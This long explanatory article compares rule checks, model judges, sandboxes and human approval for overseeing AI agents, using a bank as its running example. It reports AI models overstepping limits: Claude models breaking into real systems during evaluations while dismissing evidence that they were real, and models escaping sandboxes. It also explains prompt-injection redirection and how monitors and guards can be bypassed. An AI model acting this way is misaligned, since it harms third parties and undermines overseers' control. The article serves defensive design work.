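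Their system uses a language model to turn the written policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking the bill and asking for consent. The researchers checked the graphs by hand. Before the agent answers each customer message, a separate judge reads the conversation, the tool results and a saved record of how far each request has progressed. It follows the graph to the first step the agent hasn't completed and sends the agent its next instruction. A fact such as eligibility counts only if a tool result confirms it, while the customer's own messages are enough for choices and consent.

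For late fees, the bank's graph could include the step "tell the customer about the deadline for claims". The judge would then remind the agent about the deadline before it wrote its reply, which is better than blocking an email that leaves it out.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as both agent and judge. Each figure is the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts:

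| | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| ToolGuard (checks written as code) | 52.0% | not tested | not tested |
| PolicyGuard (a judge for each database change) | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide's lead over ToolGuard and PolicyGuard on the airline tasks could be due to chance, as could all the differences in retail. The telecoms result is far too large to be chance. By the researchers' count, 54% of the requirements in the telecoms policies must be met in a particular order, compared with less than 5% in the airline and retail policies. A judge that tracks the procedure is therefore most useful when the policy sets out steps in order. If the policy is a list of conditions, a check at the moment of action does about as well.

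PolicyGuide is also expensive and slow. The judge costs $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation, mostly because it writes an audit of more than 2,000 tokens each time it runs. At 10,000 conversations a day, the bank would pay $3,400 to $5,600 a day for the judge alone. The average retail task took 194 seconds instead of 35, and tasks in the other domains also took more than five times as long.

The version that Kang and colleagues tested also doesn't enforce the judge's verdicts. If the agent attempts a change that the judge hasn't authorised, the system removes the call and gives the agent guidance. It then stops intercepting calls until the next customer message, so the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it. If the judge fails to respond, the agent proceeds without it. The bank could use PolicyGuide to improve the agent's conversations, but it would still need a rule check for transfers.

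### Letting the agent judge itself

In *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), the agent checks its own actions against the rules, without a separate judge. Before each run, software fetches the relevant rules from a server and puts them in the agent's prompt. The agent has to reason about whether each action complies, then choose to proceed, change its plan or ask a person. The server stores the agent's reasoning.

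This lets the agent plan around a rule, as it can with any rule in the prompt, instead of running into refusals. The agent also already has the whole context, and the bank can change a rule on the server without changing the agent. Bandara and colleagues also draw on workplace research finding that people follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them than when someone merely enforces them.

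The test used agents that order stock for a supermarket chain, with four scenarios and ten runs of each. The agents made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs, and the reasoning added an average of 0.65 seconds. One of the two mistakes involved a $45,000 order, where the rules required a person to approve anything above $10,000. The agent asked for approval in nine of the ten runs. In the other, it had the right rule but still reached the wrong conclusion, which wouldn't happen with a program that simply compares the two amounts.

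Bandara and colleagues claim that this approach produces more robust compliance than external enforcement, but they didn't compare it with an external checker. Their example of an agent handling a case that the rules didn't foresee is also weak. The agent declined to contact an unverified supplier, but the rules already prohibited this. As they acknowledge, a language model doesn't internalise rules as an employee does, because it reads them from the prompt each time. The design is therefore a well-organised set of instructions in the prompt with a log attached. A prompt injection that redirects the agent may also redirect its reasoning about the rules. They recommend adding a deterministic check where an application can't tolerate varying decisions.

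In one PolicyGuide experiment, which is a better test of the idea, Kang and colleagues put the graph in the agent's own prompt and removed the separate judge. On 40 telecoms tasks, the agent succeeded in all four attempts at 32.5% of tasks, compared with 25.0% without the graph and 67.5% with the judge. In retail, adding the graph to the prompt lowered the figure from 57.5% to 35.0%. At least for this model, having the procedure in the prompt helped much less than having a separate judge keep track of it.

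### The two bank cases

The designs suggest these results for the transfer and the email:

| Check | $6,000 transfer, limit $5,000 | Polite email with a false promise |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Always denies | Allows |
| Content classifier | Allows, since an amount isn't offensive or secret | Allows, since the email fits no category |
| Judge that can't see tool results | Usually denies | Probably allows |
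| Judge that sees tool results | Usually denies | May deny |
| The agent's own reasoning | Usually denies | Probably allows, since the agent believed the promise when it wrote it |

Using a judge for the transfer adds cost and occasional errors to a decision that a rule already makes perfectly. Only a judge has much chance of assessing the email correctly, and only if it can compare the promise with the bank's refund terms and the customer's records.

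The bank must then decide whether to give its judge tool results. Auto mode withholds them because attackers can plant text in them, but a judge without access to the records can't detect when an email contradicts them. PolicyGuide's judge does get tool results. When simulated customers lied about their eligibility to get forbidden changes, 8.7% of attempts succeeded with PolicyGuide, compared with 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 20.0% without a guard. The bank could reasonably compromise by giving the judge the refund terms and a few ledger fields, such as fee type and claim status, but no free text that an outsider could have written.

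AWS's advice to treat a language model as an untrusted actor also applies to a model judge, although an attacker must mislead both the agent and the judge, which is harder than misleading one. An attacker can't persuade a rule, but can still give it false information.

The designs also differ in how well they explain a refusal. Cedar names the rule behind its verdict, and anyone can check that the rule produces that verdict. A model judge can write a paragraph explaining why an email is misleading, which is more helpful to the agent, but the paragraph may not reflect what determined the decision. Claude Code now usually returns only the category name, such as "Data Exfiltration".

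A model judge is slower and more expensive, but it can handle cases that nobody anticipated. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. To prevent this with a rule, an engineer would have had to think of that site and every similar one beforehand. The bank's misleading email poses the same problem, since there are too many ways to give a customer the wrong impression to list them all.

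### Why most blocked actions are harmless

Harmful actions are rare, so most of the actions that even an accurate checker blocks are harmless. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the checker blocks every harmful action but also 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. The checker blocks all 100 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the actions it blocks are harmful.

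In general, the share of blocked actions that are harmful is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of all actions that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. With auto mode's published rates (a recall of 83% for overeager actions and a false-positive rate of 0.4%), the same million actions would produce 83 real alarms and about 4,000 false ones. That is still about 48 false alarms for each real one. The first stage alone would produce about 900.

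Rules have the same problem. If 1% of honest customers' transfers are above $5,000, the size limit blocks about 100 honest transfers for each fraudulent one, even though it always compares the amounts correctly. The verification rule blocks far fewer honest transfers because honest customers can verify themselves.

One remedy is to send the judge fewer actions. If nine out of ten harmless actions are simple lookups and a rule allows them without review, the judge reviews about 100,000 harmless actions instead of a million. With the same 1% error rate, it blocks about ten harmless actions for each harmful one. Auto mode's list of tools that bypass the judge has this effect and also saves money. The list has to be right because the judge never reviews calls to the tools on it.

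Another remedy is to make each false alarm less disruptive. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 checked calls has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming that the errors are independent. If every block ended the session, many long tasks would not finish. Auto mode therefore tells the agent that the action was too risky and lets it look for another way. In interactive sessions, it asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

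Whether 100 false alarms per real one is too many depends on the costs. If a false alarm costs the bank $5 in staff time and a fraudulent transfer costs $4,000, the bank should be willing to spend $500 to stop one fraud. The same ratio would probably be intolerable for routine emails.

### A classifier's score inside a rule

Since June 2026, AgentCore has offered a combination of the two approaches. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that a rule at the gateway can use a classifier's result as a condition. The bank could use this to stop its agent from emailing passwords:

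```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank__send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"bank-gateway"
)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::SensitiveInformation(
    ["PASSWORD"], [context.input.text])
    .maxConfidenceScore()
    .greaterThan(decimal("0.5"))
};
```

When the agent proposes an email, the classifier scores the text, and the policy engine compares the score with 0.5. If the score is 0.62, the engine denies the email. If the score is 0.41, this rule has no effect and the email goes through.

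The verdict follows mechanically from the classifier's score, which can be wrong. If the classifier scores a real password at 0.41, Cedar applies the rule correctly and the password goes out. The available classifiers detect offensive content, prompt attacks and sensitive information, so combining them with Cedar rules doesn't help with the misleading email.

It does give the bank one place to write and log both kinds of check. It also lets the rules cover a tool's output, which AWS rules can refer to only through a guardrail. For example, the gateway can let an action run and then withhold any output that contains an email address. Jinno got this to work, but found that the gateway refused every response the agent streamed, including harmless ones.

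Jinno also found that the gateway denies a request when it can't evaluate a guardrail condition. This is safer than plain Cedar, which skips a rule that causes an error. But in one test, it meant that a single rule covering two AI services worked for one and blocked every request to the other. Using a separate rule for each service solved the problem.

The bank should use a classifier's score mainly to make enforcement stricter, as Governance-as-a-Service does with its trust factor. Here, that means using the score in forbid rules. If a low score could permit a transfer that the other rules refuse, any wrongly low score could let money out.

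## How do rule checks compare with sandboxes?

Rules, classifiers and model judges decide whether a proposed action may happen. A sandbox instead limits what any action can reach, including actions nobody anticipated.

### What each one misses at the bank

Suppose the bank runs its support agent in a sandbox whose only network connection leads to the gateway. A customer asks the agent to send $1,800 to his landlord, but text planted in a payment reference makes the agent fill in a thief's account number. The customer is verified and the amount is below the cap, so the bank's two rules allow the transfer. The sandbox doesn't stop it either, because a transfer to the thief uses the same connection as a transfer to the landlord, and the money moves in the payment system, outside the sandbox.

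The bank could add a rule that allows payments only to known recipients, as NOMOS does. A sandbox can enforce this rule only if it also reads the contents of each request, which is itself a rule check.

Suppose the bank has a second agent that writes and runs scripts to produce a weekly complaints report. One of its scripts tries to send the complaints file directly to an unknown server. The script makes no tool call, so the gateway has nothing to check, but the sandbox blocks the connection.

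| Action | Gateway with the bank's rules | Sandbox that can reach only the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| $1,800 from a verified customer to a thief's account | Allows | Allows |
| $6,000 from a verified customer to his landlord | Denies | Allows |
| A script sends the complaints file to an unknown server | Never receives the request | Blocks |
| A script deletes a file in its own working folder | Never receives the request | Allows |

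The two controls work well together because the sandbox can force actions through the check. In the design Brooker recommends, the sandbox blocks all of the agent's network traffic except to the gateway, so the gateway's rules apply to every outside action. He adds that the tools behind the gateway must not have unexpected side effects. If `read_statement` also accepted a web address to send the statement to, the agent would have a second way out. Brooker thinks most cloud tools already handle this well because their developers assume that some clients are malicious.

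### Trusted Remote Execution

AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents Rex, an open-source tool that builds a sandbox from rule checks. Rex is for work on live servers, such as reading logs or restarting a service. A script normally has all the permissions of the account that runs it, so a script meant to read a log can also delete it. When an agent writes a script and runs it immediately, nobody reviews the code first.

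Rex scripts use Rhai, a small programming language with no built-in access to the machine. To read or write a file, a script must call an operation that Rex provides, and Rex checks each call against a Cedar policy before carrying it out. In AWS's example, the policy permits opening and reading files, but the script tries to write a greeting to a file and read it back. Rex blocks the first step and returns an error that names the operation and the file. Once the server's owner updates the policy to also permit creating and writing files, the same script runs to the end.

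Unless Rex itself has a flaw, a script can't avoid the check, which is what Anderson required of a reference monitor. But the agent can use only Rhai and the operations Rex provides. This suits routine server maintenance better than software development, where an agent needs to run ordinary programs.

### OpenShell

OpenShell, an open-source system from the chip maker NVIDIA, puts limits around ordinary programs, so NVIDIA says existing coding agents can run in it without modification. NVIDIA (2026) lists four components. The sandbox isolates the agent and restricts its access to files and processes. The supervisor runs outside the sandbox and checks outgoing requests. The gateway manages the sandboxes and their policies. The policy prover checks whether a policy's permissions stay within the organisation's maximum.

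Suppose the complaints agent uploads its weekly report to an outside firm that publishes the statistics. Part of its policy could look like this, following the format in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*:

```
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /complaints]
  read_write: [/sandbox, /tmp]

network_policies:
  weekly_report:
    name: weekly-report
    endpoints:
      - host: stats.example.com
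        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: "/weekly/**"
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
```

The agent can read the complaints but not change them, and it can write in only two folders. It can't open any path missing from both lists. The Linux kernel enforces these limits, even when the agent runs code it has written or launches other programs.

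The network section works more like a rule check. The program `curl` is allowed to send data to one section of the firm's website. The supervisor denies a connection from another program, or to another host, and logs the reason. It can allow a read and block a write through the same service. It keeps the real passwords outside the sandbox and inserts them only into requests that pass its checks. But if the operator leaves out the line `protocol: rest`, the supervisor checks only the program, host and port, not the contents.

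An operator can change the network rules while the agent is running, but has to create a new sandbox to change the file limits. Before approving a change, the operator can run the policy prover, which either proves that the new permissions stay within the ceiling or gives an example of an action that would exceed it.

### Tether

The policy above permits the complaints agent to read the complaints, write a report and upload it. If the agent copies the complaints into the report and then uploads it, the policy permits every step and the customers' data leaves the bank.

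A rule that takes earlier actions into account could help if the service had a record of which files each command had read and written. The text of a command often doesn't show this, especially when the command runs a script. Running the command to find out might cause the harm the bank wants to prevent.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, solve this problem by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system:

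1. Tether places a temporary layer over the real disk. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. While the command runs, Tether records its system calls, which are its requests to the kernel. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request.
3. From these records, Tether infers what the command did, in terms of 11 basic actions such as read, copy, delete and upload.
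4. A policy engine compares the actions with the rules and with labels that record how sensitive each file is.
5. If the rules permit every action, Tether applies the changes to the real disk and updates the labels. Otherwise it discards the layer and any request it is still holding.

The proxy has to forward or drop each request while the command is still running, because the command may be waiting for a reply. Tether therefore bases the decision on everything the command has done so far. It can't recall a forwarded request if the command breaks a rule later, so it can't try out a bank transfer before deciding whether to allow it. It could only hold the request, as a gateway does.

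System calls don't show exactly which data went where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote something unrelated.

### How the labels change

In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, each label has a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and an integrity level (Trusted or Untrusted). Files, network addresses and the agent's context (the information the model has received so far) all have labels. When Tether combines two labels, it takes the stricter level of each kind, so (Sensitive, Trusted) and (Public, Untrusted) give (Sensitive, Untrusted).

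The main actions change the labels as follows:

| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Read a file into the agent's context | Tether combines the context's label with the file's |
| Copy a file | The copy gets the label of the original, combined with that of its new folder |
| Join several files | The result gets the combined label of all of them and of its folder |
| Write to a file from the context | Tether combines the file's label with the context's |
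| Upload a file or send data | No change, but the rules check the labels first |

The paper's main example has an agent with access to `servers.csv`, a file with a company's inventory, and `report.txt`, a harmless status report. The company wants to let the agent upload reports to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but not the inventory. Someone has labelled the inventory Sensitive, and everything else is Public. In simplified form, the rule permits an upload only if

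σ(file) ⊑ Public

where σ(file) is the file's current label and ⊑ means "is no stricter than". The agent then issues three commands:

| Command | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | Public | allow | Public |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

During the first command, the program opens the report, reads it and connects to GitHub. Tether infers an upload of `report.txt`, finds that the file is labeled Public and forwards the request. The second command reads one file and writes another, which Tether interprets as a copy. The policy allows any action that no rule forbids, and no rule covers this copy, so Tether applies the change to the real disk and labels the report Sensitive. The third command is identical to the first, and Tether infers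 the same upload, but it drops the request because the report is now labeled Sensitive.

The OpenShell policy that Sistla and colleagues wrote for this example allows all three commands, because nothing in it connects the contents of an upload with the file they came from. Dogwood can deny the third command with a rule that looks for an earlier copy. However, if the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the rule needs a second version for two copies, and a third for three. If there are m kinds of copying action and the policy has to cover chains of up to k copies, the number of patterns is

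m + m² + … + mᵏ

With three kinds of action, covering chains of up to four copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a chain of five would still get through. Tether needs only one rule because the label passes from each copy to the next.

A broader Dogwood rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory. This would catch chains of any length, but it would also block a status report that the agent had copied from a public template. Tether allows that upload because the template's label is Public.

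### When the model has read the file

The simplified rule checks only the file's label. The fuller version also checks the label on the agent's context, because a model with the inventory in its context could write parts of it into any file or message. If the agent displays `servers.csv` on the screen, its context becomes Sensitive. From then on, the rule blocks every upload to an outside host, even of the untouched template. The version of Tether in the paper has no action that lowers the context's label, although Sistla and colleagues say one would be easy to add.

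This limits what Tether's labels could do for the bank's support agent. `read_statement` returns the statement directly to the model, so the context would become Sensitive at the first call, and the agent could no longer send email outside the bank. Schneider's two-state monitor imposes the same restriction. Labels are most useful when data moves between files without passing through the model. The complaints agent could work this way if its scripts processed the complaints and displayed only a completion message.

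### What the proofs cover

Tether's policy language is part of Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved several properties of the policy language, including that adding a permissive rule can't override an existing denial and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged.

They also proved seven guarantees for the 24-rule policy used in their tests, including that Secret data never enters the agent's context. In simplified form, the argument starts from a context whose confidentiality is at most Sensitive. Only two of the 11 actions, reading from the machine and receiving data from the network, can raise that level, and the policy denies both if the source is Secret. Any permitted action therefore combines two values that are at most Sensitive, so the result is also at most Sensitive. Because no single permitted action can break the guarantee,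 no sequence of them can.

This result is stronger than Cedar's because Cedar's analysis covers one request at a time. A language model writes Tether's proofs, but Lean checks them, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false guarantee.

The proofs concern the 11 abstract actions. They don't establish that Tether infers the right actions from the system calls, or that people have labelled the right files. The default label in the tests was Public and Trusted, so if nobody labels the inventory, the agent can upload it even though every proof still holds.

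To look for errors in the inference, Sistla and colleagues generated random sequences of file operations, carried each one out in different ways, and compared Tether's verdicts and labels with the correct ones. They also had an AI model try to get past Tether in a small test environment. The model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the gaps it exposed. This test counted only the kinds of action that Tether models, so it provides little evidence about whether other kinds could get past Tether.

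### Tether and auto mode

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judge reviews most of the agent's actions. They replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, which give agents realistic jobs in system administration and software engineering. In the harmless runs the agent did only its assigned job, while in the harmful runs it also pursued a harmful side task.

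Auto mode used Claude Sonnet 5 as its judge. The researchers tested it once with its standard instructions and once with Tether's policy added. The totals for both benchmarks were:

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, standard instructions | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

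Giving the judge the policy reduced its false alarms but also its recall, because it applied the list of permitted network addresses inconsistently. Its verdict on the same run could also change between attempts. Tether had the advantage of observing what a command did, whereas auto mode had to predict it from the command and the conversation.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task hadn't called for, and seven involved network hosts that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues argue that Tether was right to flag these 57, which is fair, since an administrator would probably want to know about an unrequested change to the list of user accounts. The other 17 are harder to defend. A command that searches the whole disk for a word opens every file, including Secret ones, and Tether treats them all as read.

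Each percentage refers to whole runs, so it isn't comparable with the 0.4% of individual tool calls that Anthropic reports for auto mode. Tether's clear advantage in this test is that it caught every harmful run, whereas auto mode with the policy missed 37.

### What the perfect score leaves out

The 344 harmful runs are the ones Tether could model. Sistla and colleagues excluded runs they couldn't replay faithfully, for example because they couldn't imitate an outside service the agent had used. They then kept only runs in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind Tether could trace and interpret. This is a sensible way to test whether the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure what share of all harmful behaviour Tether would stop. It also favours Tether over auto mode, which can at least attempt the excluded runs.

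Among the remaining runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena needed judgement of content. For instance, an agent with permission to edit a program might make a harmful change to it. That change uses the same system calls as a helpful one, so no rule about files and labels can separate the two, though a model judge might.

Other excluded runs used databases or processes that kept running in the background. Tether can't yet follow data through either, but it can detect when an agent uses them. A stricter policy banning both could let it intercept a further 36.3% of runs on the first benchmark and 71.5% on the second. Such a policy would be safe but hardly practical for a bank, where most useful work involves a database.

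The way the policy was developed is another reason for caution. A language model drafted it, and the researchers tested each draft on benchmark traces and revised it until it met the seven guarantees without blocking too many harmless runs. They set each task's labels and exceptions from the description of the assigned job, without using information about the harmful side task, but they still repeatedly corrected the policy on the kind of data used to score it. ActGov's rules blocked most legitimate work when its developers moved them to an unfamiliar benchmark, and Tether's false-positive rate could also rise at a new company. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop.

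Tether is also a prototype. Its tracing tool slowed the experiments considerably, and it can decrypt secure web traffic only for the imitation services in the tests. Unlike earlier systems, Tether did show that a formal policy can control an agent with a general-purpose shell without blocking most of its work. The 100% should not be read as the share of attacks that a company could expect to stop.

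### When the sandbox has a hole

Every system described here relies on the sandbox being closed where its operator thinks it is. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its test environments were open in places it had thought were closed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. The models broke into real organisations' systems while pursuing the exercise. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the environments, knew about the connection.

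In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment covering four incidents. The earliest happened in January, and nobody found it until August. A broken sandbox can easily go unnoticed for that long because the agent's ordinary work continues.

The prompt had no effect on the network and may have made matters worse. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems they reached were real, and judged their conduct reckless as well as mistaken. It believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but says secure infrastructure can be only one of several layers of defence.

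The models were running without the usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests. When Anthropic later applied several monitors to the three incidents it had studied in depth, auto mode's judge would have blocked two. Another kind of monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterward, would have missed one of the three incidents because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. This supports auto mode's practice of hiding the agent's explanations from its judge.

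Even a correctly configured sandbox can fail. Anthropic contrasts its incidents with OpenAI's, in which models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Testers also sometimes open a sandbox on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave a Claude model internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

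A small configuration choice can weaken a sandbox. In OpenShell's "best effort" mode, if a policy lists a folder that doesn't exist, OpenShell skips that entry with a warning and applies the rest. In the stricter mode, which is better for a bank, a missing folder stops the sandbox from starting. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* documents the default for each setting and the risk of relaxing it.

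The sandbox's settings need to be tested as well as read. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the exercises, and monitoring the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The bank can test the sandbox at start-up, as it does its rules, by running a short script inside it. The script tries to contact an outside server that the bank owns, open a file the agent shouldn't read and write to a folder the agent shouldn't change. The test passes only if all three attempts fail. The bank should also check the outside server's log, because a request could have got out even if the script received no reply.

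## When should a person approve the action?

Neither the bank's rules nor its sandbox stopped the $1,800 transfer to a thief. An employee who looked at it might have stopped it, because the customer had asked to pay his landlord and his rent had always gone to another account. None of the bank's rules compares a payment with the reason the customer gave for it.

The main argument for human approval is that a person can use context that the rules lack and notice a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. A person can also make an exception, such as for the verified customer's $6,000 deposit on a flat. And a named employee can answer for the decision afterwards, which a program can't do. The objections are that approval delays customers, tires reviewers and often requires them to judge an action without the facts they need.

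### One held transfer

Suppose the bank adds a rule that an employee must approve any transfer above $1,000 to a recipient the customer has never paid. At 14:05 the agent proposes to move $1,800 from account 4417 to account 9052, and the service returns "require approval". The rest could work like this:

1. The gateway holds the call and stores its exact arguments. It tells the agent that the transfer is waiting, so that the agent doesn't tell the customer the money has gone.
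2. An employee sees both account numbers, the amount and the rule that held the transfer. The gateway takes these from the stored call, not from the agent's description of it.
3. The employee approves or rejects the transfer on a page that the agent can't reach.
4. After an approval, the service confirms that the arguments still match the stored ones and runs all the rules again on current facts.
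5. The service marks the approval as used, runs the tool, and logs the outcome with the employee's name.

If the employee approved only "a transfer for this customer", a redirected agent could change the destination afterwards, so the approval has to apply to the transfer's exact arguments. The approval system in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is designed this way, with a new check if the arguments change after the review. The paper cites research on coding agents which found that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs.

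The approval should also expire, perhaps after 15 minutes. If the payment system is down until the evening and the customer reports a stolen phone in the meantime, an approval given that afternoon shouldn't release the money. The second rule check would stop the payment only if one of the rules uses such reports. A request that nobody answers should also expire and count as refused.

Finally, the approval should work only once. Otherwise an agent that retries after a timeout could send the $1,800 twice.

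### How Agentao decides when to ask

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness that returns allow, prompt or deny for each tool call, where "prompt" means asking a person. It goes through six layers in order and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

| Layer | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Built-in safety checks | Deny |
| Read-only mode, if it is on | Deny any tool not marked as read-only |
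| Restrictions for this run | Deny |
| Rules from the host (the application that contains the agent) | Allow, prompt or deny |
| Rules of the current permission mode | Allow, prompt or deny |
| The tool's own setting | Prompt if the tool requires confirmation, otherwise allow |

The first three layers would return no decision on the $1,800 transfer. In the fourth layer, the bank's rule about new recipients would return "prompt".

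Unlike in Cedar, the order of the rules matters in Agentao. If an earlier host rule allows every transfer below $5,000, Agentao never reaches the rule about new recipients. The last layer also needs care. According to the paper, Agentao refuses unknown tools and malformed calls, but it allows a call to a known tool if no rule mentions the tool and nobody has marked it as requiring confirmation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a safer arrangement that checks deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends everything else to a person. This gives people more requests to review.

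When the rule check returns "prompt", Agentao asks the host to confirm that call. If the host refuses, the model receives a message not to try the same thing another way. In the published procedure, Agentao collects the answers for all the calls in a turn before running any of them and doesn't check the rules again. An approved transfer could therefore wait while the employee decides on another one. The bank would have to add the expiry and the second check itself.

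In one of Jin and colleagues' three examples of Agentao, an agent answers support tickets, and a host rule lets it send a reply only if its confidence is at least 0.9. They say a host could refer lower-confidence replies to a person for review instead of denying them. However, the model fills in the confidence value itself, so a prompt injection could raise it and bypass the review.

In another example, a scheduler starts the agent at a fixed time to write a digest, when nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. The host has to decide in advance what the agent may do, and a denied action can end the run with an error. The bank has the same problem when customers write at three in the morning. Unless it pays for a night shift, actions that require approval have to wait until morning.

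The examples show how the parts fit together, but Jin and colleagues report no measurements, such as how often Agentao makes the right decision or how much time it adds.

### How much work a rule creates

Suppose the bank's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, the rules hold 2% of them, and each review takes three minutes. That makes 200 reviews and 600 minutes, or ten hours of work a day. The rule that selects the cases changes this figure far more than faster reviewing could. With invented but plausible numbers for the bank:

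| What the rule holds | Reviews a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 500 |
| Every transfer | 3,000 | 150 |
| Transfers to new recipients | 600 | 30 |
| Transfers above $1,000 to new recipients | 200 | 10 |
| Transfers above $3,000 to new recipients | 40 | 2 |

The last rule is cheap, but it would let the $1,800 transfer to the thief through without a review.

The bank also needs enough employees working at busy times. One employee can handle 20 requests an hour. If 40 arrive during the lunch hour, 20 are still waiting when it ends, and the last customer waits about an hour.

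The three minutes are an assumption, and people may take much less. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants answered 18 requests in an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, the bank's employees would finish all 200 reviews in under half an hour without looking at anyone's payment history. The bank should log how long each review takes.

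### Does a high approval rate mean careless review?

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August it put the figure at 97% and argued that a rate this high suggests many people approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. If one of the bank's 200 held transfers is fraudulent, a perfect reviewer approves the other 199, or 99.5%, which is only half a percentage point less than a reviewer who approves everything. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do refuse some requests. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the comparison is weak evidence of how carefully they read prompts.

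Showing people requests that they should refuse gives better evidence. Anthropic did this in the test where paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Partway through each coding session, it replaced one prompt with a dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

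This is the most direct evidence that attention declines with volume, though it has weaknesses. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes couldn't damage their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to let a model judge replace most prompts. Even so, bank employees would have to do several times better than the testers to be much use. If the rules hold one fraudulent transfer a day and reviewers catch 13.6% of them, the reviewers stop about one a week.

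Many people switch off approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told it to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

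The bank can measure its own reviewers the way Anthropic did, by occasionally adding a fake request that they should reject. The service is set to refuse this request whatever they decide.

### When people write the rules themselves

In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

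One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant. In a third group, each participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Excess actions approved when asked |
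|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| Model passes on ten actions | 10.0 | 46% |
| Writes own rules | 10.9 | 67% |

Approving an action isn't always careless. In the first group, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Nobody had asked for the call, but accepting it was understandable.

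The model nearly halved the number of prompts, but people didn't get better at refusing. The small difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Still, the result suggests that cutting requests from 18 to ten may not be enough to make people examine them carefully.

The third group was the least well protected, blocking about 20 percentage points less of the excess behaviour than the first group. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually approved the actions when asked. For private data, "never" would have blocked only unwanted actions, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know which actions were coming, so they may have thought it sensible to decide later. Yan concludes that "ask" isn't a neutral compromise between the other two options. For the bank, holding a transfer for review protects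 the customer only to the extent that the reviewer catches bad transfers.

### Giving the reviewer the right facts

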